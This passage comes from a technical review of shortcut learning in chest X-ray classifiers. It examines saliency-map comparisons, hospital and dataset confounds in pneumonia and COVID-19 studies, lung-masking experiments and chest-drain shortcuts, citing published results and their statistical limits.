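Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the shares of the two maps that fall on the chest, and *a* is the share of the image that the chest covers. Both maps are for the same image, so *a* and the highest possible enrichment, 1/*a*, are the same for both networks. Tight framing of the X-ray can therefore no longer give one network an advantage, and an error in the mask affects both scores, though not always equally.

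Pairing does nothing about the randomness of training. Two runs of one recipe with different seeds give different networks, so the unit to count is the training run, not the image. In an invented example, researchers train five networks on each of two datasets and average the enrichment of each network over the same test images. The first five networks have a mean of 1.50 and a standard deviation (SD) of 0.10, the other five a mean of 1.20 and an SD of 0.12. The standard error of the difference is

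√(0.10²/5 + 0.12²/5) = 0.07,

so the difference of 0.30 is about four standard errors. If the datasets made no difference, a gap this large would arise in roughly 3 of 1,000 such experiments.

With only one network per dataset, the same data could be badly misleading. If the paired differences over 1,000 images have an SD of 0.5, their mean has a standard error of only 0.016. Yet two networks both trained on the first dataset would typically differ by about √2 × 0.10 = 0.14, which is nearly nine standard errors. The test would correctly detect that the two networks differ, but it would not show why.

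### How much two runs of the same recipe differ

The variation between runs can be very large. Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, compared maps from the same transformer after different training sessions, using 1,000 X-rays with pneumothorax. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images *u* and *v* in small windows:

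SSIM = [(2μᵤμᵥ + *c*₁)(2σᵤᵥ + *c*₂)] / [(μᵤ² + μᵥ² + *c*₁)(σᵤ² + σᵥ² + *c*₂)]

Here μᵤ and μᵥ are the means in the window, σᵤ² and σᵥ² are the variances, σᵤᵥ is the covariance, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1, and maps with no common pattern score near 0.

| Saliency method | Same transformer, trained again | Larger against smaller transformer |
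|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.116 | 0.082 |
| Transformer multi-modal explainability | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Min-roll-out | 0.71 | 0.46 |

The second and third methods combine the transformer's attention weights across its layers. Retraining the same network changed the Grad-CAM maps almost as much as switching to a network of a different size. So if one such transformer is trained on each of two datasets, a difference between their Grad-CAM maps does not show that the datasets caused it.

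The figure of 0.116 doesn't necessarily apply to every network. Grad-CAM is less well defined for transformers than for convolutional networks. SSIM is also a strict measure, since two maps can each have 60% of their total saliency on the lungs and still have a low SSIM because their peaks are in different places. A region score may therefore vary much less between models than the maps it is computed from, but this has to be measured for each network and saliency method.

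High repeatability alone doesn't make a saliency method good. A method that just traced the outlines of the ribs would produce the same map for every network and so get a perfect SSIM.

### Pooled hospitals with different disease rates

Zech and colleagues did much to raise concern about hospital shortcuts in chest X-ray networks. They trained DenseNet-121 networks to detect pneumonia on images from the NIH, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both, and used images from a hospital network in Indiana for external testing. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

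| Training data | AUROC at NIH | AUROC at Mount Sinai | AUROC on both, pooled | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test, although within each hospital it did no better than the network trained only on that hospital. Its advantage came from pairs with one patient from each hospital, where knowing the hospital is usually enough to rank the two patients correctly. In Indiana its score dropped to 0.815. The drop shows that the pooled test overstated the network's performance, but not that pooling the training data harmed it, because 0.815 was still the highest score of the three networks. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

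Mount Sinai and the NIH differ in more than their pneumonia rates, so Zech and colleagues also built five training sets that differed only in the pneumonia rate at each hospital. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH / Mount Sinai | Internal AUROC | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
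| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The internal score rises and the external score falls as the rates move apart in either direction. A classifier that used only the hospital would score ½ + (*p* − *q*)/2, which is 0.76 at the most extreme rates, so much of the internal gain could have come from identifying the hospital. The gap between internal and external scores is well established for all four unbalanced sets. The decline within the Indiana column is less certain, because the confidence intervals there are nearly 0.2 wide and overlap.

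These five training sets would have been ideal for comparing saliency maps, but the activation maps that made the paper well known come from a separate network, trained to identify the hospital system. That network classified over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images correctly. For 100 NIH images, Zech and colleagues calculated what each cell of the 7 by 7 grid would predict by itself. On average, 35.7 of the 49 cells predicted the NIH with at least 95% certainty, and every image had at least 21 such cells. The corners contributed most strongly to the prediction.

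The printed maps of individual images give a more local impression, with a bright spot on the metal token that marks the patient's side. To make them, the team subtracted the evidence for the other two hospital systems and then the average over the image, because otherwise so many cells contributed that the token didn't stand out. The maps show that the token was available as a cue and was influential in identifying the hospital, but they don't show whether the pneumonia networks used it.

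The same problem can occur within a single hospital. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the ward images and 32.8% of the emergency department images. The team found only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

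### Two COVID-19 datasets

A more extreme version of the pooled design appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic, with every positive image coming from one source and every negative image from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this design to find out what networks trained this way learn. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on each of two datasets and tested each network on both.

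| | Dataset I | Dataset II |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 positive | 408 images, from figures in publications and from websites | 1,596 images, from several hospitals in the Valencia region |
| COVID-19 negative | 112,120 images, from the NIH | 96,270 images, from PadChest, a single hospital in the same region |

Dataset I is modeled on the data used for many early COVID-19 classifiers. Dataset II was meant to be the better case because both of its parts come from one region and one research team published them. But the parts cover different periods and different ranges of hospitals.

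Networks trained on Dataset I had a high AUROC on the internal test but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. (Guessing scores 0.5, so a fall from 1.0 to 0.75 would be a loss of half.) More surprisingly, networks trained on Dataset II also did well internally and poorly externally, so a common region had not removed the problem.

DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks, which might have been less prone to learning shortcuts, generalised no better. The meaning of the label could also have changed, because published X-rays tend to show visible disease, whereas the Valencian labels were based on laboratory tests. But the drop remained when the team counted a Valencian image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. These checks make shortcuts the most likely explanation, though they don't rule out that some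 true signs of disease became harder to recognise in images that were processed differently.

#### What the maps marked

The team computed the saliency maps with expected gradients, using the COVID-negative training images as references. Each map shows which parts of an X-ray move the output away from its average over negative images. Some maps highlighted the lung fields. Many also highlighted laterality markers, whose style differed between the positive and negative sources, and arrows and other annotations, which occurred only in the images from publications. Others highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. The map for one positive X-ray was brightest at the bottom corners, and the map for another highlighted only the diaphragm.

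Radiologists don't routinely use the heart or the diaphragm to assess COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues suspect, based on anatomy, that these regions revealed the patient's position or the view. They report no region scores, so their comparison of lungs and markers is no more precise than "frequently."

The two groups of networks also had different references, because each used its own negative training images. Strictly, this means the saliency method changed along with the training data. The change probably mattered little, since DeGrave and colleagues found similar maps when they checked a few X-rays with references from the other dataset.

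#### Translating negative images into positive ones

A saliency map depends on one classifier, so the team trained a CycleGAN to see what distinguished the positive and negative images in general. A CycleGAN includes two image-translating networks. Here, *G* turns negative X-rays into apparently positive ones, and *F* does the reverse. Two more networks are trained to distinguish the translated images from real ones, which forces *G* and *F* to produce convincing translations. A penalty keeps *F*(*G*(*x*)) close to *x*, so that a translated image remains recognisably the same X-ray.

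The translation to "positive" made both lungs paler, as COVID-19 does. It also frequently added or removed markers and annotations and changed the brightness of the borders. So the datasets contained both real signs of the disease and shortcuts. The classifiers reliably assigned the translated images to their new class, which means the translation had altered most of the features they relied on. Because it altered lungs, markers and borders at once, this result doesn't show how much each contributed.

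#### Swapping markers and moving shoulders

DeGrave and colleagues addressed that question by editing one feature at a time. They swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and recorded the change in the log odds, the logarithm of *P*/(1 − *P*), where *P* is the predicted probability of COVID-19. Pasting anything into an X-ray can change a network's prediction, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as a control.

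| Edit | Change in log odds | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Negative image has its clavicles and shoulders moved to the top corners | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

A change of +13.85 multiplies the odds by about a million, enough to raise a predicted probability from 0.1% to 99.9%. The third edit was based on the maps. They marked the shoulders in positive images, where the shoulders tend to lie at the upper border, but not in negative images, where they lie slightly lower. After the edit moved the shoulders, the map of the edited image marked them too.

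These edits show that the marked regions affect the output, which the maps alone could not show. The controls make this evidence convincing, because a few random patches had even larger effects than the markers, and a large change would have been hard to interpret without the controls. However, the numbers cover only one pair of X-rays and one further image, and don't include an average effect over the dataset.

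#### Shortcuts that survive an external test

DeGrave and colleagues warn that the performance that remains on external data may not be genuine either, because some shortcuts, such as the use of portable machines, also work at other hospitals. They trained networks to recognise the patient's sex and the view (AP or PA), and both tasks transferred well to the other dataset. The difference in positioning between positive and negative images also occurred in both datasets.

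From this they conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from detecting COVID-19. This conclusion combines the performance lost on external data, for which the evidence is good, with an estimate of how much of the remaining performance came from shortcuts that also work on external data. They show that such shortcuts were available and that a network responded to one of them, positioning. An external test in which the positives and negatives come from the same hospital, machines and period would give stronger evidence than any saliency map.

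### Different starting weights

Most chest X-ray networks start with weights learned on other images, usually everyday photographs from ImageNet, and are then trained further on X-rays. Those earlier images are also training data, and Haynes, Johnston and Elyan (2024), in *Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery*, varied them while keeping the later training the same. They fine-tuned three DenseNet-121 networks on part of a collection of 184 COVID-19 images from mixed sources and 5,000 negative images from CheXpert, and used the rest as the internal test set.

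The best-controlled external test uses 426 positive and 426 negative X-rays from one hospital in Granada, all PA views from the same period, so the classifier cannot use the hospital to tell them apart. In the internal test images, a black box covered either the lungs or, as a control, a random region.

| Starting weights | Internal AUROC | AUROC in Granada | Internal, random box | Internal, box over lungs |
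|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.946 | 0.571 | 0.917 | 0.877 |
| ImageNet, then chest X-rays | 0.629 | 0.743 | 0.597 | 0.453 |
| Chest X-rays, then a private COVID-19 collection | 0.881 | 0.772 | 0.864 | 0.614 |

The ImageNet network performs best on the internal test but is close to guessing on the Granada data. It still scored 0.877 on the internal test with the lungs covered, so it evidently relied little on them. Covering the lungs instead of a random area reduced the third network's performance far more, and that network did better on the Granada data. But it had previously been trained on over 3,000 additional COVID-19 images, which may explain its success just as well as its earlier training on chest X-rays.

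The second network had no such help and still reached 0.743 in Granada, which is the strongest support for chest X-ray pretraining in the study. Its occlusion result is less informative because it scored only 0.597 on the internal task with a random box, and a network that barely distinguishes the classes has little performance to lose. Haynes and colleagues averaged every figure over three training runs, which guards against a lucky seed. They computed no saliency maps, but their results suggest that the ImageNet network's maps would highlight the lungs less on the same X-rays.

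### Drift during training, and rankings that depend on the method

Maps also change while a network trains on a single dataset. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared maps from two stages of the same training run. The first stage trained only the new output layers and kept the ImageNet weights frozen, and the second unfroze those weights. The network classified X-rays as normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 or lung opacity, and its AUROC rose from about 0.97 in the first stage to over 0.99 in the second.

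The comparison used only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. A changed map therefore can't result from a corrected error, but this restriction excludes the harder images. Elangovan and Ting marked every pixel above 20% of a map's range and computed the intersection over union (IoU) of the marked areas from the two stages. They used two methods related to Grad-CAM: Grad-CAM++, which weights whole feature maps using higher-order gradients, and LayerCAM, which gives each cell its own weight. They also report the ordinary correlation between each image's maps from the two stages.

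| Network | IoU, LayerCAM | IoU, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable maps by IoU under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 has the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Only the top two models swap places, and ResNet50V2 comes last both times, although Elangovan and Ting describe the change as a complete reversal. The effect can be larger for particular diseases, as on COVID-19 images, where InceptionV3's IoU fell from 0.720 with LayerCAM to 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that claims about stable explanations must name the saliency method and be tested with at least two methods.

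The correlations in their results suggest that the measure matters even more. By correlation, ResNet50V2 has the *most* stable maps under both methods, and under LayerCAM the order of all three networks is the reverse of their order by IoU. This is probably because broad maps get a higher IoU under a fixed threshold. If two unrelated maps each exceed the threshold in 80% of the image, the marked areas will overlap in about 64% of it and together cover 96%, which gives an IoU of 0.67 by chance. A high IoU may therefore mean that a network's maps are broad at both stages, regardless of how the values inside the marked area change.

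Two further choices limit how well the averages describe chest X-rays in general. The averages are weighted by class, so tuberculosis gets more than half of the total weight despite making up 4.2% of the test images. There is also no comparison with a second run of the same training, so we can't tell how much of the change comes from unfreezing the layers and how much would appear between any two runs with different seeds.

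Researchers comparing datasets should choose the saliency method and the measure before looking at the maps, then repeat the analysis with another method. If the networks trained on data from hospital A score higher on lung attention with both methods, the finding is worth explaining. If the ranking changes between methods, the data may still have had an effect, but its direction is still unknown.

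### Comparison with a network trained to detect the shortcut

Two networks' maps can differ for reasons other than a shortcut. OSCAR, the method introduced in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025), adds a third network that learns the suspected shortcut directly. It compares the suspect network with this third network, using a network trained on balanced data as the reference.

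Their chest X-ray experiment used pleural effusion as the disease and the patient's sex as the shortcut. The suspect network learned from 10,000 AP images from CheXpert: 4,975 of women with an effusion, 25 of women without, 25 of men with and 4,975 of men without. The reference network learned the same task from 2,500 images of each combination of sex and effusion status. The detector learned to recognise sex from the balanced images.

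All three networks then receive the same test images. OSCAR divides each saliency map into regions, takes the mean attention in each region, and ranks the regions from most to least important. The median rank of a region over all test images goes into the network's rank profile. Ranks remove differences of scale, so one network with sharper maps doesn't dominate. The main result is the partial correlation between the profiles of the suspect (S) and the detector (D), given the reference (R):

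*r*(S,D | R) = [*r*(S,D) − *r*(S,R) × *r*(D,R)] / √{[1 − *r*(S,R)²] × [1 − *r*(D,R)²]}

The correction is needed because saliency maps from almost any two chest X-ray networks will rank the middle of the image above the corners. Suppose the suspect's map and the detector's map correlate at 0.6, but each correlates with the reference's map at 0.7. The partial correlation is then (0.6 − 0.49) / 0.51 = 0.22, so most of the apparent agreement between the suspect and the detector is shared with the reference.

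On the effusion task, the partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for ResNet50 and 0.76 to 0.80 for InceptionV3, depending on how Achara and colleagues divided the image. High values were expected because only 50 of the 10,000 images were exceptions. "Effusion" and "female" were therefore nearly the same label, and the suspect had practically learned the detector's task. The trend across training sets is more informative. As the team raised the share of exceptions in the training data from 10% to 40%, the partial correlation moved towards zero, and accuracy improved in the patient group where it was lowest.

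OSCAR also distinguishes between a network using information and merely containing it. A simple classifier could read the patient's sex from the internal features of the suspect ResNet50 with an AUROC of 0.924, and from those of the balanced network with an AUROC of 0.909, although the balanced network relied on sex far less. The rank profiles showed this difference in reliance, but the internal features did not.

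The method assumes that the images are roughly aligned and that the reference network depends less on the shortcut. Its test may overstate significance because it shuffles the regions as if they were independent. Neighbouring regions take their values from the same few cells of the Grad-CAM grid, so the effective number of regions is smaller than the number shuffled.

The design could be adapted to hospitals by training the third network to predict the hospital, as Zech and colleagues did with one of their networks. A high partial correlation would then support the suspicion that a pneumonia network identifies the hospital. A low one would be weaker evidence against this than it would be for a localised cue. Most individual cells in Zech and colleagues' maps were enough to identify the hospital, so two networks might both rely on the hospital's identity but infer it from different parts of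 the image.

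## Hiding or editing parts of the image

When a saliency map highlights the lungs, researchers can check it by blacking out the lungs and testing the classifier again. If the classifier still works, it did not need the lungs. Researchers can also black out everything except the lungs, which removes the borders, the laterality markers and most of the text. They can run such an experiment in two ways, and a result like "the network scored 0.86 without the lungs" means something different in each.

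### Masking at test time and retraining on masked images

In the simpler design, researchers train a network on complete X-rays and mask only the test images, so the result applies to that particular network. In the retraining design, they also mask the training images and train a new network on them. This tests the images rather than the original network, by measuring how well the remaining part predicts the label when a network has nothing else to learn from.

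Suppose every pneumonia patient in a collection has a white patch in the lungs and the letters "ICU" in a corner of the image, and no healthy patient has either. A network trained on the complete images might use only the patch, in which case blacking out the lungs at test time would reduce it to guessing. A new network trained on images with the lungs blacked out would learn to use the letters and score perfectly. The new network's success would show that a shortcut was available, but not that the original network had used it.

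| Design | Good score without the lungs | Poor score without the lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Masking at test time only | This network does not need the lungs | It needs them, or the unfamiliar images confuse it |
| Retraining on masked images | The rest of the image predicts the label | The rest of the image predicts little |

A network that scores well with the lungs hidden may still use them when they are visible, if another part of the image carries the same information. The good score also doesn't prove that the network uses a shortcut, since some diseases have real signs elsewhere in the chest.

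### Five versions of the PadChest images

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, used both designs on 93,203 frontal X-rays from PadChest, with lung masks from CheXmask. They trained DenseNet-121 networks to detect an enlarged heart, pneumonia, pneumothorax, pleural effusion and atelectasis, which is the collapse of part of a lung. Each image came in five versions:

- the complete image;
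- the image with the lungs removed along their outline;
- the image with a rectangle around the lungs removed;
- only the lungs, cut out along their outline;
- only the rectangle around the lungs.

The team trained five networks on each version and tested every network on all five versions. The table below gives the average results for effusion from the networks trained on complete images. Just before its output, one of these networks computes 1,024 numbers for each image. The last column compares the numbers for a masked image with those for the complete one, where 1 means that the two sets are proportional.

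| Test images | AUROC for effusion | Similarity to the complete image |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs removed along their outline | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Only the lungs, along their outline | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Only the rectangle around the lungs | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The networks ranked patients well without the lungs but could not rank them at all from the lungs alone, where they scored 0.47. This score is weak evidence that they ignored the lungs, because lungs on a black background are the least familiar of these images to the networks, as the similarity column shows. A tight outline can also cut off the fluid of an effusion, which the rectangle keeps.

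The score of 0.86 is better evidence, because unfamiliar images can easily lower a score but are unlikely to produce a high one. Much of the information the networks used was evidently outside the lung outline. Some of it could be the fluid itself, particularly as the CheXmask outlines are least accurate at the bottom of the lungs.

Removing the whole rectangle resolves most of this doubt, since it also removes the base of the lungs and the heart. Networks trained and tested on such images still reached an AUROC of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. Pneumonia is a disease of lung tissue, so a score of 0.74 from the shoulders, abdomen and borders must come largely from something other than the pneumonia. That could be signs of which hospital took the image, but tubes in the neck or the posture of a very ill patient would also help the network.

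#### A radiology resident and the SHAP maps

Sourget and colleagues gave 75 test images to a radiology resident with five years of experience to find out whether a doctor could still recognise signs of disease in the masked images. The images without lungs included 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two. Both were in images with the lungs removed along their outline, and one was an enlarged heart, which that mask leaves visible. This makes it unlikely that the networks relied on ordinary signs of disease in these images. However, the test was small and had only one reader, who also found complete X-rays difficult, partly because nobody had said whether they were AP or PA views. Unlike the retrained networks, the resident had not trained on thousands of masked images.

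SHAP maps gave a partial explanation. For an enlarged heart, they marked the heart and, in one patient, a pacemaker. Pacemakers are more common in patients with heart disease but don't enlarge the heart. On images without lungs, the maps marked areas at the edge, and Sourget and colleagues could see no reason for the network to use them. They point out that a shortcut spread over the whole image, such as scanner noise, may not show up in such maps.

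#### The test on American images

The team also tested all the networks on 22,004 complete images from ChestX-ray14. Networks trained on complete PadChest images scored 0.72 for both effusion and an enlarged heart, 0.62 for pneumonia, 0.59 for atelectasis and 0.56 for pneumothorax, well below their scores on PadChest. Networks trained without the lungs mostly scored between 0.51 and 0.58, which fits the suspicion that they had learned features specific to PadChest.

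But networks trained on only the lungs scored no better, at 0.53 to 0.60. The test changed only the hospital for networks trained on complete images, but for every network trained on masked images it also removed the masks. A fair comparison for those networks would need ChestX-ray14 images with the same masks as in training.

### When the map marks the right structure

Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, taken with three different cameras. The task was to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors look for it at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and compare the disc's size with that of the cup, a pale hollow in the centre of the disc. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

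The results initially suggested that the networks used the optic disc. Networks trained and tested on the disc alone had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.68 on complete photographs. Removing the disc lowered the AUROC to 0.58, and removing a rectangle around it lowered it to 0.44. SHAP maps of complete photographs also marked the disc, but they marked the edges of the eye too, where the three cameras leave different borders and text.

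The team then slightly enlarged the masks for only one of the two classes. When that class was glaucoma, the AUROC of the networks trained on the disc alone rose to 1.0. The ratio of cup to disc had not changed, so these networks responded to the size of the visible area. A saliency map centred on the disc would look the same whether the network measured the cup or only the disc. The experiment is less conclusive about networks trained on complete photographs, because a mask gives the disc a sharp black edge that a real eye doesn't have. Still, a map that highlights the heart or lungs in a chest X-ray could similarly come from a network that measures the patient's build.

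### Blanking everything except the lungs

In *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022) asked whether the impressive COVID-19 classifiers of the early pandemic were a "success story or dataset bias". They compared two datasets. One came from 11 medical centres in the Valencia region, with a laboratory test on the day of each X-ray. The other was COVIDx, a popular collection that merges several public sources. All of its negative images came from one source, and its positive images came from five others.

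Networks trained on COVIDx did very well on COVIDx and poorly on the Valencian images. To test whether networks were learning to recognise the source of an image, the team trained them on positive images from COVIDx and negative ones from Valencia, then tested them on positive images from Valencia and negative ones from COVIDx. Guessing would have found about half of the COVID-19 patients, but these networks found 4% to 8% because they had learned to classify Valencian images as negative.

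The saliency maps seemed to explain the failure. Dhont and colleagues used XRAI, a version of integrated gradients that scores whole segments of an image, and looked at the top-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of each image. The highest-scoring segments were often outside the lungs, frequently in places where text or symbols can appear. The obvious remedy was to set every pixel outside the lungs to zero and retrain the networks.

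The table gives precision (the share of positive answers that were correct), followed by recall (the share of COVID-19 patients that the network found). Half of the test images were positive, so guessing gives a precision of 0.5.

| Network trained on COVIDx | COVIDx, complete | COVIDx, lungs only | Valencia, complete | Valencia, lungs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.98 / 0.85 | 0.97 / 0.80 | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.61 / 0.43 |
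| ResNet50 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.97 / 0.87 | 0.61 / 0.48 | 0.63 / 0.64 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.98 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.80 | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.61 / 0.51 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.95 / 0.86 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.63 / 0.71 |

Removing the places that the maps had marked hardly helped, and the bias remained. Internal performance stayed almost the same, and precision on the Valencian images stayed at 0.61 to 0.63. Two networks found more of the Valencian patients than before, but there was still a large gap between the datasets.

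Dhont and colleagues conclude that the networks recognised the source from overall pixel values, such as contrast and noise, and not from text. They ruled out text because text and symbols are normally outside the lungs. Their conclusion agrees with Dack and Dai's finding that grey values alone help to identify a collection, but the networks could also have used the lung outline and the severity of the disease.

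The team had applied histogram equalisation to all the images to make them more alike. This may have helped less than expected, because equalisation replaces each pixel's brightness with its rank among all pixels in the image. If a black border fills 10% of one X-ray and 30% of another, the darkest lung tissue ends up at about 0.1 in the first and 0.3 in the second. If the team masked the images after equalising them, the brightness of the lungs would still depend on how large the border had been.

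The networks trained only on Valencian images were mediocre, with a precision of 0.65 to 0.76 and a recall of 0.59 to 0.71, but they performed about as well on COVIDx. Their maps rarely fell on the lungs, as was also true of the networks that failed on new data. Dhont and colleagues judged the maps by eye, and a region score might have separated the two groups.

#### Information on both sides of the outline

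In *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*, Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues (2021) retrained five networks on each of five versions of an earlier COVIDx release to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal X-rays. ResNet-50's accuracy was 93.3% on complete images, 91.7% on the lungs alone, 92.7% on everything except the lungs, and 89.7% with rectangles over the lungs. Across the five networks, removing the lungs along their outline lowered accuracy by at most 4.4 percentage points, and covering them with rectangles lowered it by 3.6 to 10 points.

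Together with the results of Dhont and colleagues, this means that COVIDx labels were easy to predict from the area inside the lung outline or the area outside it, so no single region was responsible. Grad-CAM maps didn't show this, since they typically marked the lungs when the lungs were visible and places such as the stomach and arms when they were not. The maps may have been accurate for each network, but a developer who saw only the maps of complete images would not have learned how little the task depended on the lungs.

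Isolating the lungs sometimes removes part of a shortcut. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Their best score for COVID-19 fell from 0.94 on complete images to 0.83 on the lungs alone. They also trained networks to identify the source of each image, and the best average score for the two main sources fell from 0.93 to 0.78. The source was therefore harder to identify from the lungs alone, but the networks could still often do it.

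The averaged LIME and Grad-CAM maps also moved to the lungs after masking. For LIME this is nearly inevitable if it hides regions by filling them with black, because the masked area is already black and doesn't change. In that case, a map on the lungs results from the mask and is weak evidence of what the network learned.

### Shortcuts inside the lung fields

The best-documented shortcut inside the lungs is the chest drain, a tube that lets out the air in a pneumothorax. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) reviewed the errors of a DenseNet-121 trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothoraces the model missed had no drain, and then labelled whether each pneumothorax in the test set had one.

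| Patients with pneumothorax | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

A patient with a drain is already receiving treatment, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can kill. The network was thus worst at finding the patients who would benefit most from it, and the overall score hid this because, by the team's count, 80% of the cases had drains. (That count doesn't quite fit the table. If both groups shared the same comparison patients, the overall AUROC would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91.)

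The gap alone doesn't prove that the network detects drains, because patients with drains may also have larger, more visible pneumothoraces. But in *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), networks gave higher scores for pneumothorax when a drain was present, even in patients labelled as having none. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) confirmed earlier findings on two public datasets and released drain labels for other researchers.

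The size of the effect depends on the network and on how researchers group the patients. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal features of MedCLIP, a model that learned from X-rays and text. On ChestX-ray14, the classifier scored 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. They appear to have compared patients with drains only to other patients with drains, and the drain gives no advantage in such a comparison. Their drain labels, which a program had produced, were also unreliable for patients without pneumothorax. The program had missed a drain in three of the five images that the team inspected.

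Networks can learn to detect pneumothorax without seeing chest drains. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* excludes all images with drains and reports AUROCs above 0.94. A lung mask would not fully remove the drain from an image, because the part that lies over the lung would remain visible.

A network can also identify an image's source from the lungs themselves. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) list many COVID-19 studies that took their pneumonia or normal images from children aged one to five, while the average COVID-19 patient was over 40. A network could separate these groups by the size of the lungs and rib cage. Ben Ahmed and colleagues infer this from the datasets' composition and from other work showing that networks can learn size. They did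 not test the classifiers in the studies they list.

In their own experiments, they avoided the children's images and cropped each X-ray to a rectangle around the lungs to remove letters and arrows in the corners. A network trained on COVID-19 images from Germany and pneumonia images from the NIH then had an AUROC of 1.00 on new images from the same sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. When both classes came from the Valencia region, the AUROCs were 0.96 and 0.63. Cropping removed the most visible shortcuts but left differences in exposure, contrast and image processing within the rectangle. The score of 0.38 is worse than chance, which suggests that one of these differences was associated with the opposite class at the new hospitals.

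### Signs of disease outside the lungs

Attention outside the lungs can be appropriate, such as on an enlarged heart or the fluid of an effusion. The broader chest region used by Chapagai and colleagues allows for both, unlike a mask that follows the lungs.

Tight masks can therefore remove signs of disease along with the shortcut. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) compared tight and loose lung masks for classifying five abnormalities. Tight masks reduced performance, and loose masks recovered part of the loss. The paper attributes this to the tissue around the lung roots and edges. That is plausible, but a looser mask also includes more tubes and text, so a better score on internal data can't establish whether the tissue or these confounders helped.

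*MultiCOVID* (Hardy-Werbin, Maiques and colleagues, 2023) found the same ambiguity within one hospital group in Barcelona. Its networks classified images as COVID-19, heart failure, other pneumonia or healthy. Their accuracy was between 67% and 74% whether they were trained on complete images, on the lungs alone or on everything else. The team names heart size as a real sign of disease outside the lungs, and oxygen tubes and intravenous catheters as possible confounders.

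These accuracies warrant some caution because healthy patients made up 69% of the collection. If the test images had the same mix, a network that always predicted "healthy" would also score 69%. The three networks' accuracies might then be so similar partly because none of the networks had learned much.

### What a mask adds to an image

Masking removes information, but it also creates an image that no X-ray machine would produce. When Sourget and colleagues plotted the internal features of a network trained on complete X-rays, the images clustered by mask. A poor score on masked test images may therefore reflect the black area rather than the missing information. Reporting AUROC helps a little, since it doesn't change when every patient's score shifts by the same amount. Covering a random area of the same size, as Haynes and colleagues did, is a better safeguard.

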